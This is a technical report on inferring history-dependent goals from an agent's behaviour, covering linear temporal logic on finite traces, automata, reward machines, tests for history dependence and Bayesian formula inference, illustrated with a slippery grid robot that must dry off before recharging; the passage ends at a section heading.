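# Inferring temporal logic specifications and reward machines from an agent's behavior

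## Goals that depend on history and the languages for writing them

Goal inference is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of its behavior. The agent may be a person, a robot, or a program that learned its behavior by trial and error. Most methods look for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, under which the agent's actions make sense as an attempt to collect a high total. This works for goals like "get to the door" but works badly for goals with stages, where the right next move depends on what has already happened. For example, a courier has to collect a parcel before delivering it, and a night guard who has just checked the east wing should head for the west wing. To infer goals like these, some researchers look for a formula of temporal logic, which is a logic for statements about sequences of events. Others look for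 an automaton or a reward machine, which keeps track of how far a task has got.

### Agents, rewards and the inverse problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that shrinks rewards the later they come. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on earns the return

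G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and a policy is optimal when no other policy has a higher expected return.

"Markov" refers to the absence of memory. Where the agent lands depends on its current state and action, however it got there. A reward can have the same property or lack it. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a reward that may depend on the whole trajectory, and call it Markovian when

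R(ζ·(s, a)s′) = R(ζ′·(s, a)s′)

for any two earlier histories ζ and ζ′. The same last step earns the same pay, whatever came before it. A Markov reward, then, depends only on the current state and action (and, in some definitions, on the state that results).

Reinforcement learning goes from a reward to a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) goes the other way: Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed it as the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The trouble is that too many rewards fit. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give the bluntest case, a reward of zero everywhere, under which every possible behavior is optimal. One way out is to ask for probabilities instead of a single answer. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse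 Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with the evidence of an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. The same rule applies to goals of any form. For a candidate goal φ, a set of demonstrations X and an environment M (an MDP without its reward), Bayes' rule reads

P(φ | X, M) ∝ P(φ) · P(X | φ, M).

The posterior probability of a goal φ is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the demonstrations, which is the probability that an agent pursuing φ would have produced them. If that agent follows policy π, the likelihood of one demonstration is the product, over its steps, of p(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s). The transition terms p(s′ | s, a) are the same for every candidate goal, so they cancel when an investigator compares the likelihoods under two candidates, leaving only the action probabilities π(a | s). Computing these action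 probabilities requires a modeling assumption about how well the agent pursues its goal.

### The wet robot

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested their method on a robot in a small grid. The robot can attempt to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 1/32 it slips and moves left instead. Within ten time steps it has to touch a recharging tile while avoiding lava, and if it steps into water it has to visit a drying tile before it recharges. They supplied six demonstrations without marking which had succeeded. In one, the robot kept slipping left and ran out of time before it could dry off.

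A follow-up by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, moved the robot to an 8×8 grid where wind pushes it down with the same 1/32 probability. In their motivating example, the robot tries to go left, slips into water, visits a drying tile, and continues. An observer who believes the robot's only goals are to avoid lava and recharge cannot explain the visit, because a shorter path to the charger was open.

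Bayes' rule can measure how strongly a detour to the drying tile supports the drying rule. Suppose an investigator gives prior probability 0.8 to the plain goal (avoid lava, recharge) and 0.2 to the goal that includes the drying rule. Suppose a wet robot would visit the drying tile 5% of the time under the plain goal and 60% of the time under the goal with the drying rule. The products are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so after a single detour the drying rule has posterior probability 0.12 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 0.75. The robot's accidental slip into the water is useful because its next moves help distinguish the two goals, which a run entirely on dry tiles could not do.

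From here on, this report uses the same task, simplified so that an episode ends as soon as the robot enters a recharging tile or lava, or when time runs out. The state is only the robot's position. It does not include whether the robot is wet, and wetness does not change how the grid works.

### Why no reward on tiles expresses the drying rule

Suppose the robot can reach both the charger and the drying tile from a given tile. Path A arrives at that tile at time t through water, and path B arrives at the same time over dry ground. From there, route C goes directly to the charger, and route D passes the drying tile first. Under the drying rule, AC fails, while AD, BC and BD succeed.

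Under a Markov reward the return of a whole path is the return of its first part plus the discounted return of its second part. The first part therefore drops out of any comparison between two continuations:

G(AD) − G(AC) = γᵗ[G(D) − G(C)] = G(BD) − G(BC).

The drying rule requires the left-hand side to be positive, since the detour turns a failure into a success, and the right-hand side to be zero, since both dry paths succeed, or negative if the robot also cares about saving time. The two sides are equal, so no choice of tile rewards can meet both requirements. This is still true when the robot can slip, because G(C) and G(D) then become expected returns and the equation still holds.

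Rewarding the robot for touching the drying tile does not solve the problem, because it sends the dry robot there as well. Penalizing it for entering water makes it avoid water, but once the robot is wet, that penalty is part of G(A), which has already cancelled. Adding a wetness flag to the state, which is called state augmentation, would work, but an investigator can add the flag only after guessing that wetness matters.

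*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines which tasks a Markov reward can capture, using three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. For each definition, the paper proves that some environment and task exist for which no Markov reward works. The wet robot is a failure of the trajectory kind. Some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward even though they require no memory. In one of the paper's examples, an environment has two states with two actions in each, and three of the four possible policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes those three optimal also makes the unacceptable fourth one optimal, even though none of the four uses any history. (A reward can still rank all three above the fourth if they need not tie.) So an investigator who finds that no Markov reward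 fits a set of preferences has not yet shown that the agent remembers anything.

### The goal as a formula

All the languages for history-dependent goals start from event labels, which are named facts that are true or false at a given moment. The wet robot needs the labels *water*, *drying*, *recharge* and *lava*. A labeling function L maps each state to the labels that hold there, so a path through the grid becomes a sequence of labels. On this grid each tile carries at most one label, and a plain tile carries none. The choice of labels limits which goals can be expressed. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) requires the labeling function to preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. If L did not distinguish water tiles from plain ones, no formula or machine built on L could express the drying rule.

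A specification is the set of histories that count as success. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for such sets, and computer scientists first used it to specify how concurrent programs should behave over an unlimited run. Episodes end, so work on agents often uses LTLf, the variant for finite sequences. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) sets out its properties. LTLf adds temporal operators to the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies). The table gives their meaning, with examples from a history of six moments numbered 0 to 5: plain, water, plain, drying, plain, recharge.

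| Operator | True at moment i when | In the sample history |
|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | moment i + 1 exists and φ is true there | X *water* is true at 0 |
| φ U ψ ("until") | ψ is true at some moment j ≥ i, and φ is true at every moment from i up to but not including j | ¬*recharge* U *drying* is true at 1, with j = 3 |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true at some moment from i to the last | F *recharge* is true at 0 |
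| G φ ("always") | φ is true at every moment from i to the last | G ¬*lava* is true at 0 |

Only "next" and "until" are basic. F φ abbreviates *true* U φ, and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. A sequence satisfies a formula when the formula is true at moment 0. The robot's goal is then

G ¬*lava* ∧ F *recharge* ∧ G(*water* → ((¬*recharge* U *drying*) ∨ G ¬*recharge*)).

The last clause is the drying rule. Whenever the robot is in water, it must either reach a drying tile before it next recharges or not recharge for the rest of the episode. The second alternative is included because a robot that gets wet and never recharges has not broken the drying rule. It has failed the separate requirement to recharge, and with the clauses kept apart, an investigator can score each one individually.

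In the sample history, the only water is at moment 1. Drying follows at moment 3 with no recharging in between, so the clause holds, as do the other two. If the drying tile at moment 3 were replaced with a plain one, the formula would be false. The "until" would fail because there would be no drying from moment 1 onward, and the alternative would fail because there is recharging at moment 5.

Some familiar LTL formulas change meaning on finite sequences. On an infinite run, G F φ means that φ keeps recurring, which makes it a natural way to specify a patrol. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite run, both G F φ and F G φ mean only that φ holds at the last moment. An investigator who uses the patrol formula on ten-step episodes will therefore test a much weaker goal than intended.

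### The goal as an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads the same label sequence one moment at a time. It consists of a finite set of nodes, a starting node, a transition function that gives the next node for each current node and label, and a set of accepting nodes. It accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting node when the sequence ends. Most papers call the nodes "states", but this report uses "node" to avoid confusion with states of the environment. Four nodes suffice for the robot: u₀ for "dry so far, or dry again", u₁ for "wet", u₂ for "recharged properly" and u₃ for "failed". The automaton starts in u₀, and only u₂ is accepting.

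| Node | *water* | *drying* | *recharge* | *lava* | no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (dry) | u₁ | u₀ | u₂ | u₃ | u₀ |
| u₁ (wet) | u₁ | u₀ | u₃ | u₃ | u₁ |
| u₂ (recharged) | u₂ | u₂ | u₂ | u₂ | u₂ |
| u₃ (failed) | u₃ | u₃ | u₃ | u₃ | u₃ |

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues draw two automata for their robot, one with the drying rule and one without. Removing the rule from the table above means deleting u₁ and letting water leave the automaton in u₀. The drying rule requires only that one extra node of memory. Automata are appealing for inference in large part because their nodes show what the agent has to remember, which a formula leaves implicit.

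The table matches the formula only because episodes end at the charger. If the robot continued afterward, the formula would still forbid lava and recharging while wet, but this automaton would remain in u₂. An exact match would then require five nodes. Such details are easy to miss in an English description of a task, and they determine which histories count as successes under a candidate goal.

### The goal as a reward machine

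A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a numerical reward on each transition. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues developed it in *Reward Machines* (2020) as a way to write rewards for reinforcement learning that exposes their structure to the learner. Their example is a robot in an office. The machine stays in its first node until the robot picks up coffee, then moves to a second node. It outputs a reward of 1 if the robot then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration at any point ends the episode with no reward. The general form outputs a reward function at each node, but the simple form, with one number per transition, is enough here.

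A compact definition comes from Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, who write a reward machine as a tuple

(U, u_I, AP, δ_u, δ_r).

U is the finite set of nodes, u_I the initial node, and AP the set of event labels ("atomic propositions"). The transition function δ_u: U × AP → U gives the next node, and the output function δ_r: U × AP → ℝ gives the reward. This version assigns exactly one label to every state, so a plain tile gets its own label, *none*. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the machine a set of labels at each step, which matters when several facts can be true at once.

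For the wet robot, U = {u₀, u₁, u₂, u₃}, u_I = u₀, and δ_u is the automaton's transition table. The simplest output function has δ_r(u₀, *recharge*) = 1 and is 0 everywhere else. The next table shows how the machine processes two histories. They differ only at moment 3, where the robot on the right crosses a plain tile instead of the drying tile.

| Moment | Label | Node after | Pay | Label | Node after | Pay |
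|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *none* | u₀ | 0 | *none* | u₀ | 0 |
| 1 | *water* | u₁ | 0 | *water* | u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | *none* | u₁ | 0 | *none* | u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | *drying* | u₀ | 0 | *none* | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | *none* | u₀ | 0 | *none* | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | *recharge* | u₂ | 1 | *recharge* | u₃ | 0 |

The DFA accepts the left-hand history and rejects the right-hand one, in agreement with the formula. The last row also shows that the reward is not Markov in the tile alone. If both robots step from the same plain tile onto the same charger, one receives a reward of 1 and the other receives 0. The reward depends only on the current tile and the current node, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train an agent on such a reward once the node is part of the state.

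Reward machines can also contain loops. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a car must obey right-of-way rules that depend on the road it came in on. On an ordinary road it must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection, and on a priority road it must not stop at all. The machine cycles among three nodes (on a priority road, moving on an ordinary road, stopped on an ordinary road) while the car obeys the rules, and enters a sink node after any violation.

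### How the languages compare

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent DFA, and methods such as *DeepDFA* (2026), which injects temporal logic into deep learning, rely on this. The DFA can be much larger than the formula; *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) puts its size at double-exponential in the size of the formula. Some DFAs have no equivalent LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example of "the sequence has even length", which a two-node automaton can check by alternating between its nodes but no LTLf formula can express. LTLf therefore expresses only some of the properties that automata can, roughly those that don't involve counting in cycles. It can easily express the drying rule.

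A logic with past-tense operators can express the same goals as LTLf, and sometimes reads more naturally. For example, a formula can require that when the robot is at the charger, it has touched no water since it last dried off, or has never touched any. Translating a formula from one logic to the other can make it exponentially longer in the worst case, so a search that favors short formulas will favor different goals in the two logics.

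Reward machines add numerical rewards. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) identifies the automaton of an LTLf formula with a simple reward machine whose rewards are binary. At the other extreme, Toro Icarte and colleagues show that any Markov reward is a reward machine with a single node. Between these extremes, rewards can rank outcomes that a specification treats as equal. For example, when the robot is wet, far from the drying tile and nearly out of time, it can no longer satisfy the specification, so waiting, recharging while wet and driving into lava all count the same. A reward machine that gives −1 for recharging while wet and −10 for lava ranks waiting first and lava last. Discounting also separates fast successes from slow ones, which the formula and the DFA treat alike. A reward of 1 at moment 5 is worth γ⁵ at the start, so a faster route has a higher return.

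The extra expressiveness makes reward machines harder to infer. Inferring a DFA for the robot means choosing its transitions and accepting nodes. A reward machine also needs a number on every transition, and many sets of numbers lead to the same behavior. Xu and colleagues note that two machines can also agree on every label sequence the environment allows but differ on sequences that never occur. Observing the agent in that environment cannot distinguish such machines.

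### What a state-based hypothesis misses in a trained agent

An investigator studying a trained agent can often observe its behavior but has no trustworthy statement of its goal. The reward used in training is a clue, but the agent may have learned a different goal, possibly one with stages. Fitting a Markov reward to such an agent will still produce an answer. Suppose the robot passes the junction tile ten times with the same number of steps left, five times wet and five times dry, and always takes the detour when wet and the direct route when dry. A policy that depends on position alone must use the same detour probability in all ten cases. The best value is one half, which gives the ten decisions a likelihood of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. A policy that also has access to a wet-or-dry flag can give them a likelihood close to 1. The state-based fit describes a robot with a weak,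 inconsistent preference for the drying tile, and it predicts poorly when the robot's choice depends on whether it is wet.

Specifications also carry over to new environments where rewards may not. "Avoid lava" is the same requirement on every map, though the paths that satisfy it differ. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues observe that, with a fixed reward, small changes such as moving the goal or altering the slip probabilities can change which task the reward encodes. This is a practical reason to prefer a specification, when one fits, for predicting what an agent will do outside the setting where it was observed.

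Inferring a goal that depends on history is difficult because the investigator does not know beforehand which parts of the history matter. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia treat this as the central difficulty, since a designer who knows the reward can add the right flag to the state, but in the inverse problem the reward is unknown. Adding the entire history to the state is impractical because the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

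## Testing for history dependence and adding memory variables by hand

Before searching for a formula or a machine, an investigator can check whether the agent's behavior depends on history. The check requires a record of behavior and a guess about which past events might matter. If the check supports the guess, the simplest next step is to add a memory variable that tracks those events, a quantity computed from the history, to the state and then run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

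### Comparing actions in the same state

At the junction tile, the robot can turn toward the drying tile or go straight to the charger. Suppose the record contains 100 visits to the junction, all with the same number of steps left, and the robot was wet on 50 and dry on 50. It turned toward the drying tile on 45 of the wet visits (90%) and 5 of the dry ones (10%).

A policy that ignores history has to use a single detour probability q for all 100 visits. Since the robot took the detour 50 times and went straight 50 times, the log-likelihood of its decisions (the natural logarithm of their probability) is

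50 ln q + 50 ln(1 − q).

This is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals −69.3. A policy with a "wet" flag can use 0.9 for wet visits and 0.1 for dry ones, which gives

90 ln 0.9 + 10 ln 0.1 = −32.5.

The investigator can score any other flag the same way, by splitting the visits by the flag's value and using the observed detour rate in each group. Suppose the water lies mostly west of the junction, so the robot came from the west on 40 of the wet visits and 10 of the dry ones. The flag "came from the west" then matches wetness on 80% of visits.

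| Memory variable | Detour rate, flag on | Detour rate, flag off | Best log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (all visits) | – | −69.3 |
| Wet | 90% | 10% | −32.5 |
| Odd-numbered episode (irrelevant) | 50% | 50% | −69.3 |
| Came from the west | 74% | 26% | −57.3 |

In a real sample, even an irrelevant flag raises the score slightly by chance, so the usual check is a likelihood-ratio test. If a flag is irrelevant and the visits are independent, twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of samples. The wet flag gives 73.6 and the west flag 24.0, so both pass easily. Passing is therefore good evidence that something in the history matters, but weak evidence that the investigator has found the right variable. Fitting both flags together helps show which one matters. If wet robots take the detour 90% of the time whichever side they came from, the model with both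 flags scores −32.5, which is 24.8 higher than with the west flag alone but no higher than with the wet flag alone.

Trying many flags also raises the risk of a false positive. With 20 irrelevant flags, the chance that at least one passes the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Scoring the flags on episodes not used for fitting guards against this. It is best to hold out whole episodes, because two visits within one episode are unlikely to be independent.

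### What a difference in behavior shows

The test works because an agent with a Markov reward never needs memory. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any such reward, the expected return is maximized by some stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. An agent could still use memory to break ties, for example by alternating between two equally short routes. Shehab and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions random. The optimal policy is then unique and depends only on the environment's state and the reward machine's node.

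Their test is a lemma about the history policy π_h(a | s, τ), which is the probability of action a in state s after history τ. If

π_h(a | s, τ) ≠ π_h(a | s, τ′)

for some state s and action a, then τ and τ′ lead to different nodes of the reward machine. The proof takes one step. The history policy is by definition the agent's policy at the node that the history reaches, so two histories that reached the same node would give the same probabilities. Two histories like this form a distinguishing pair. For the robot, one path to the junction through water and another over dry ground are such a pair.

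Inferring a goal from behavior also assumes that the recorded state is complete. The time remaining is the easiest variable to leave out. A robot with a ten-step limit should skip a detour it has no time to finish, even if its reward is Markov, and a robot that has slipped into water has often lost time. That is why all 100 visits above have the same number of steps left. An agent that is still learning will also act differently in early and late episodes, and one that cannot see its whole surroundings may need memory just to work out where it is.

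Finding no difference is less conclusive than finding one. Skalse and Abate point out that for any stationary, deterministic policy there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal, such as one that gives 1 for the action the policy would take and 0 for every other action. If the robot stays dry throughout the record, a Markov reward can therefore fit its behavior perfectly, and the record doesn't reveal the drying rule. The rule is also hidden if every route from the water to the charger crosses the drying tile.

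### Adding memory to the state

State augmentation replaces the state s with a pair (s, w), where w is a memory variable. For the robot, w starts at 0, becomes 1 on a water tile, returns to 0 on a drying tile and otherwise keeps its value. The new value must depend only on the old value and the new tile. A flag for "was in water exactly three steps ago" fails this condition, because its next value depends on where the robot was two steps ago, which the pair does not record. The investigator also has to add the value of w to each step of the demonstrations. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) similarly adapts the expert's demonstrations to include history, because most inverse methods assume a Markov reward.

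Planning researchers faced the forward version of this problem in the 1990s. *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) pointed out that it is often difficult to "hand craft" a state space with the right amount of history. It instead attached rewards to temporal logic formulas and used an algorithm to construct an equivalent MDP with a Markov reward. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove continued this work in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997).

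When the goal is already a reward machine, its node is the memory variable. The product of the environment and the machine has states (s, u), where s is a state of the environment and u is a node. Shehab and colleagues define its transitions and rewards as follows:

P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ_u(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise;

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δ_r(u, L(s′)).

The reward is Markov on the product. If two histories end in the same state s and node u, and the agent takes the same action a after each, it reaches each next state s′ with the same probability because the environment is Markov. The label L(s′) and the node u then determine the next node and the reward, so the probabilities of both depend only on s, u and a. The product updates its node exactly as the machine does, so every path earns the same total reward as before.

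On the product, the wet path and the dry path reach the junction in different states, (junction, u₁) and (junction, u₀), so the continuations can have different values. This removes the obstacle from the previous section, where the return of a wet path's first half canceled out of the comparison between the direct route and the detour. The state space stays small. On an 8×8 grid, the robot needs 64 × 2 = 128 product states while an episode is running, since the other two nodes occur only at its end.

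*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) shows how much the node can matter in a grid of offices with one simple task, reaching a location, and four sequential ones: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and visiting four locations in order. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that favors the least committed explanation of the data, succeeded on the simple task but failed on all four sequential ones when its reward depended only on the current observation. It succeeded on all five when the reward also depended on the node of an automaton first learned from the demonstrations. The reward-fitting method was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the added memory. The researchers supplied the event labels, so the experiment does not test what happens when labels are missing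 or wrong.

### The cost of guessing

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call adding history to the state a "common trick" in reinforcement learning. The trick depends on knowing the reward, so an investigator who doesn't know it has to guess which history to add.

Adding every flag that might matter quickly enlarges the state space, because k binary flags multiply the number of states by 2ᵏ. The 64-tile grid grows to 65,536 states with ten flags and to about 67 million with twenty. The data become too sparse even sooner. Ten flags divide the 100 junction visits among as many as 1,024 groups, so most groups are empty and many of the rest contain a single visit. A model can fit a single visit perfectly, so the log-likelihood on the fitted data rises toward zero while the predictions get worse.

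At the extreme, each state can be the full sequence of actions and positions so far, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call unrolling the environment. The agent receives its entire reward at the last step, and this reward is Markov because the state contains everything it could depend on. On a grid where a slip always pushes the robot in the same direction, each step has up to seven distinct outcomes. Four are intended moves and three are slips, since slipping during a move in that direction changes nothing. Ten steps can therefore produce up to 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) histories. To reduce the size of the unrolled process, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia store it in compressed form using binary decision diagrams.

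A wrong guess can be hard to recognize because the fitted model still seems plausible. With no flag, the robot at the junction appears indifferent between the two routes. With a nearly correct flag, it can appear to have a moderate preference. Suppose the investigator adds a flag for "has ever been in water", and on 20 of the 50 dry visits the robot had been wet earlier but had since dried off. The detour rate is then 67% when the flag is on and 10% when it is off, and the log-likelihood is −54.1. The 67% combines 50 visits at 90% with 20 visits at 10%. Splitting the visits by whether the robot has dried off since its last contact with water would separate these two groups.

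Fitting a reward to the tiles can also produce a spurious reward. Suppose the detour is two steps longer than the direct route, each step gives a reward of -1, and the odds of taking the detour are e raised to the difference in return. The robot takes the detour half the time overall, so a history-free fit has to make the two returns equal, which it does by placing a reward of 2 on the drying tile. If the drying tile then moves so that the detour is only one step longer, the fitted model predicts that the robot will visit it 73% of the time whether wet or dry, even though a dry robot gains nothing from going there.

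### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

The earlier two-state example from Abel and colleagues showed that a Markov reward can fail to capture a task that requires no memory, because under such a reward the best choice in one state cannot depend on the choice made in another.

Another of their examples is "always move the same direction" in a grid. If the agent can start on any tile, a reward that makes all four straight-line policies optimal makes every direction optimal on every tile, and so makes turning optimal too. The junction test would detect this goal, because on a tile where two paths cross, the agent continues in the direction it was already moving. Adding the previous action to the state solves the problem, because the reward can then be 1 each time the agent repeats an action.

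To estimate how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They tested each set with a linear program that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists, in polynomial time. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no such reward, and these sets became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. An investigator with a candidate task could run the same check, but a negative result can come from a difference between policies that no observer could detect. In another of their counterexamples, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) revisits, no reward can separate the good policy from the bad one because they differ only in a state that the agent never reaches.

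Skalse and Abate study three broader families of goals, and require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one. They prove that a Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of an agent with several objectives only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. This excludes, for example, an agent that tries to maximize the smaller of two totals and, except in degenerate cases, one that puts its objectives in strict priority order.

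Skalse and Abate prove a similar result about risk. An agent might prefer a certain reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the total reward. Skalse and Abate show that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. So no Markov reward can reproduce the standard concave functions. They explain both results by noting that the best choice may depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. The natural memory variable here is a running total, which can take many more values than a flag.

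Memory does not help with the third family, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks. For example, "you should always be able to return to the start" depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. In any single environment, some Markov reward ranks policies correctly for this goal, for instance by penalizing tiles that have no way back, and the junction test would find nothing unusual. But unless the goal's dependence on the environment is trivial, no single reward is correct in every environment, so a reward fitted on one map can fail on another. A linear temporal logic formula does not solve this, because it describes only what happens along a path. Skalse and Abate conclude that reward-learning algorithms, most of which fit a single Markov reward, often start from the wrong model.

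### Rewards over a window of recent states

An investigator with no particular flag in mind can let the reward depend on the last L states. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this for animals in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. Their model, SWIRL, assumes that an animal switches among a few hidden modes, such as looking for water or going home. Each mode has its own reward, which depends on the last L locations, and the chance of switching depends on the current mode and location. Fitting alternates between estimating which mode was active at each step and adjusting the rewards and switching probabilities.

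They first simulated an agent that alternated between home and a water tile on a 5×5 grid. The agent received the water reward for entering the water tile from elsewhere or for leaving it, so the reward depended on the agent's previous location as well as its current one. Only the model version with both a two-location window and location-dependent switching recovered the true rewards accurately.

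Ke and colleagues then applied their model to recordings of ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations. One location supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. Using three modes and a two-location window, they inferred rewards for seeking water, going home and exploring. In the exploring mode, the fitted reward was 1.0 for leaving the water port, 0.4 for staying there and 0.7 for reaching it from elsewhere. The higher reward for leaving than for staying makes sense for an animal that has just drunk and cannot drink again yet. A Markov reward would give the port a single value, so it could not distinguish staying there from arriving.

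Longer windows predicted held-out behavior better, and a window of four locations, the longest tested, did best. This is good evidence that the mice's choices depend on more than their current location and mode, but weaker evidence about what they remember. The water rule depends on the time since the last drink, and a four-location window records a drink only if the mouse was at the port very recently. The window may help because it correlates with the real memory variable, as the west flag did at the junction. Ke and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the mice used past locations to compensate for not knowing the whole maze.

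On a third dataset, of mice moving freely in an empty arena, adding history lowered the held-out score. Ke and colleagues propose using such comparisons to test hypotheses, and by that test the mice's behavior showed no dependence on states before the current one. But they caution that uneven timing in the data could have hidden a real effect of history. The data consisted of short behaviors such as sniffing and grooming, and the researchers had merged consecutive repeats and kept only the nine most common types, so the time between recorded states varied widely.

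Windows also require many more states and more computation. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* that a window of length L turns |S| states into |S|ᴸ, which gives 16,129 states for the maze at L = 2. Ke and colleagues report run times of 15 to 30 minutes for two-location windows and two to three hours for four-location windows in the maze, on a different processor. For the wet robot, a six-location window on the 8×8 grid has 64⁶, or about 69 billion, combinations. Nearly all of them are impossible because the robot moves one tile at a time, but even this window doesn't include a water tile visited seven steps earlier. The wet flag records that visit no matter how long ago it happened, and needs only 128 states.

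Sheng and colleagues replace the window with a small recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary of the history at each step and uses it to estimate which of several Markov rewards is active. They tested it on a simulated agent that gives up on its goal with probability min(0.15c, 0.9), where c is the number of barriers it has hit since it last switched goals. No fixed window can always recover that count, because the collisions may lie arbitrarily far back. The network had the best held-out score, although a model with no memory beyond its current mode came close.

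On the maze data, the network scored −0.65 and SWIRL with a two-location window scored −0.73, where higher is better. The comparison left out the four-location version that Ke and colleagues had found to fit best. The network's input at each step also included the action taken at that step, so its estimate of the active reward could already reflect the choice it was supposed to predict. Even if the advantage is real, the network's memory is 128 unlabeled numbers, and an investigator who wants to know whether the robot is tracking wetness would still have to work out what they represent.

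## Inferring temporal logic formulas from templates by Bayesian sampling

A temporal logic formula is readable, unlike a recurrent network's memory, but there are infinitely many formulas, and many of them fit any finite record. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) limits the search to formulas that join clauses of three fixed kinds. Its method gives each formula a prior probability, scores it against the demonstrations, and samples from the resulting posterior. The method needs the event labels and the labeling function in advance, and it uses only the sequence of labels, not the agent's actions. The original version treats every demonstration as a success. *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) extends it to demonstrations labeled as failures.

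### The formula template

Every candidate formula has the form

φ = φ_always ∧ φ_eventually ∧ φ_order,

where each part is a list of clauses joined by "and".

| Kind of clause | Form | Example from setting a table |
|---|---|---|
| Always | G τ | The hands never come too close to the centerpiece |
| Eventually | π_w → F ω_w | If there is dessert, the dessert spoon must end up in place |
| Ordering | π_v → (¬ω_w U ω_v) | The bowl must not go down until the dinner plate has |

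Here ω_w means that subtask w is complete, and π_w is a condition, known at the start of the episode, under which w matters. If the plate comes before the bowl and the bowl before the spoon, the formula also includes a clause for plate before spoon. A chain of n subtasks therefore contributes n(n − 1)/2 ordering clauses.

Two parts of the wet robot's goal fit the template, G ¬*lava* as an "always" clause and F *recharge* as an "eventually" clause. The drying rule does not fit, because the nearest ordering clause, ¬*recharge* U *drying*, would make even a dry robot visit the drying tile before recharging. The clause can't be made conditional on the robot getting wet, since that happens partway through the episode and the template evaluates conditions at the start. An investigator could add the drying rule as a fourth kind of clause, since Shah and colleagues note that the approach works for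 any set of templates joined by "and". But someone would have to think of the rule first, as with the wetness flag.

### Priors over clauses and orderings

Each candidate "always" or "eventually" clause enters the formula independently with probability 0.8. For the ordering clauses, Shah and colleagues offer three priors, each written as a small random program:

- **Single chain.** All subtasks form one sequence, and every permutation is equally likely.
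- **Sets of chains.** The program shuffles the subtasks and goes through the list, starting a new chain after each subtask with probability 0.3. Order matters within a chain but not between chains.
- **Forest.** The program inserts the shuffled subtasks one at a time. Each starts a new tree with weight 5, or joins an existing tree with weight equal to the number of subtasks already in it. If it joins one, the program repeats the draw among the branches below that tree's root. A subtask must precede everything below it, but separate branches can go in any order.

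The choice of prior can rule out the correct formula. A single chain cannot express "1, then 3, then 5, with 2 and 4 at any time", however many demonstrations support it. Sets of chains and forests can, but their priors can give the same ordering very different probabilities. For five subtasks, the probability of having no ordering at all is only 0.3⁴ = 0.8% under the sets-of-chains prior, but 5/6 × 5/7 × 5/8 × 5/9 = 21% under the forest prior.

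### Two ways to score a formula

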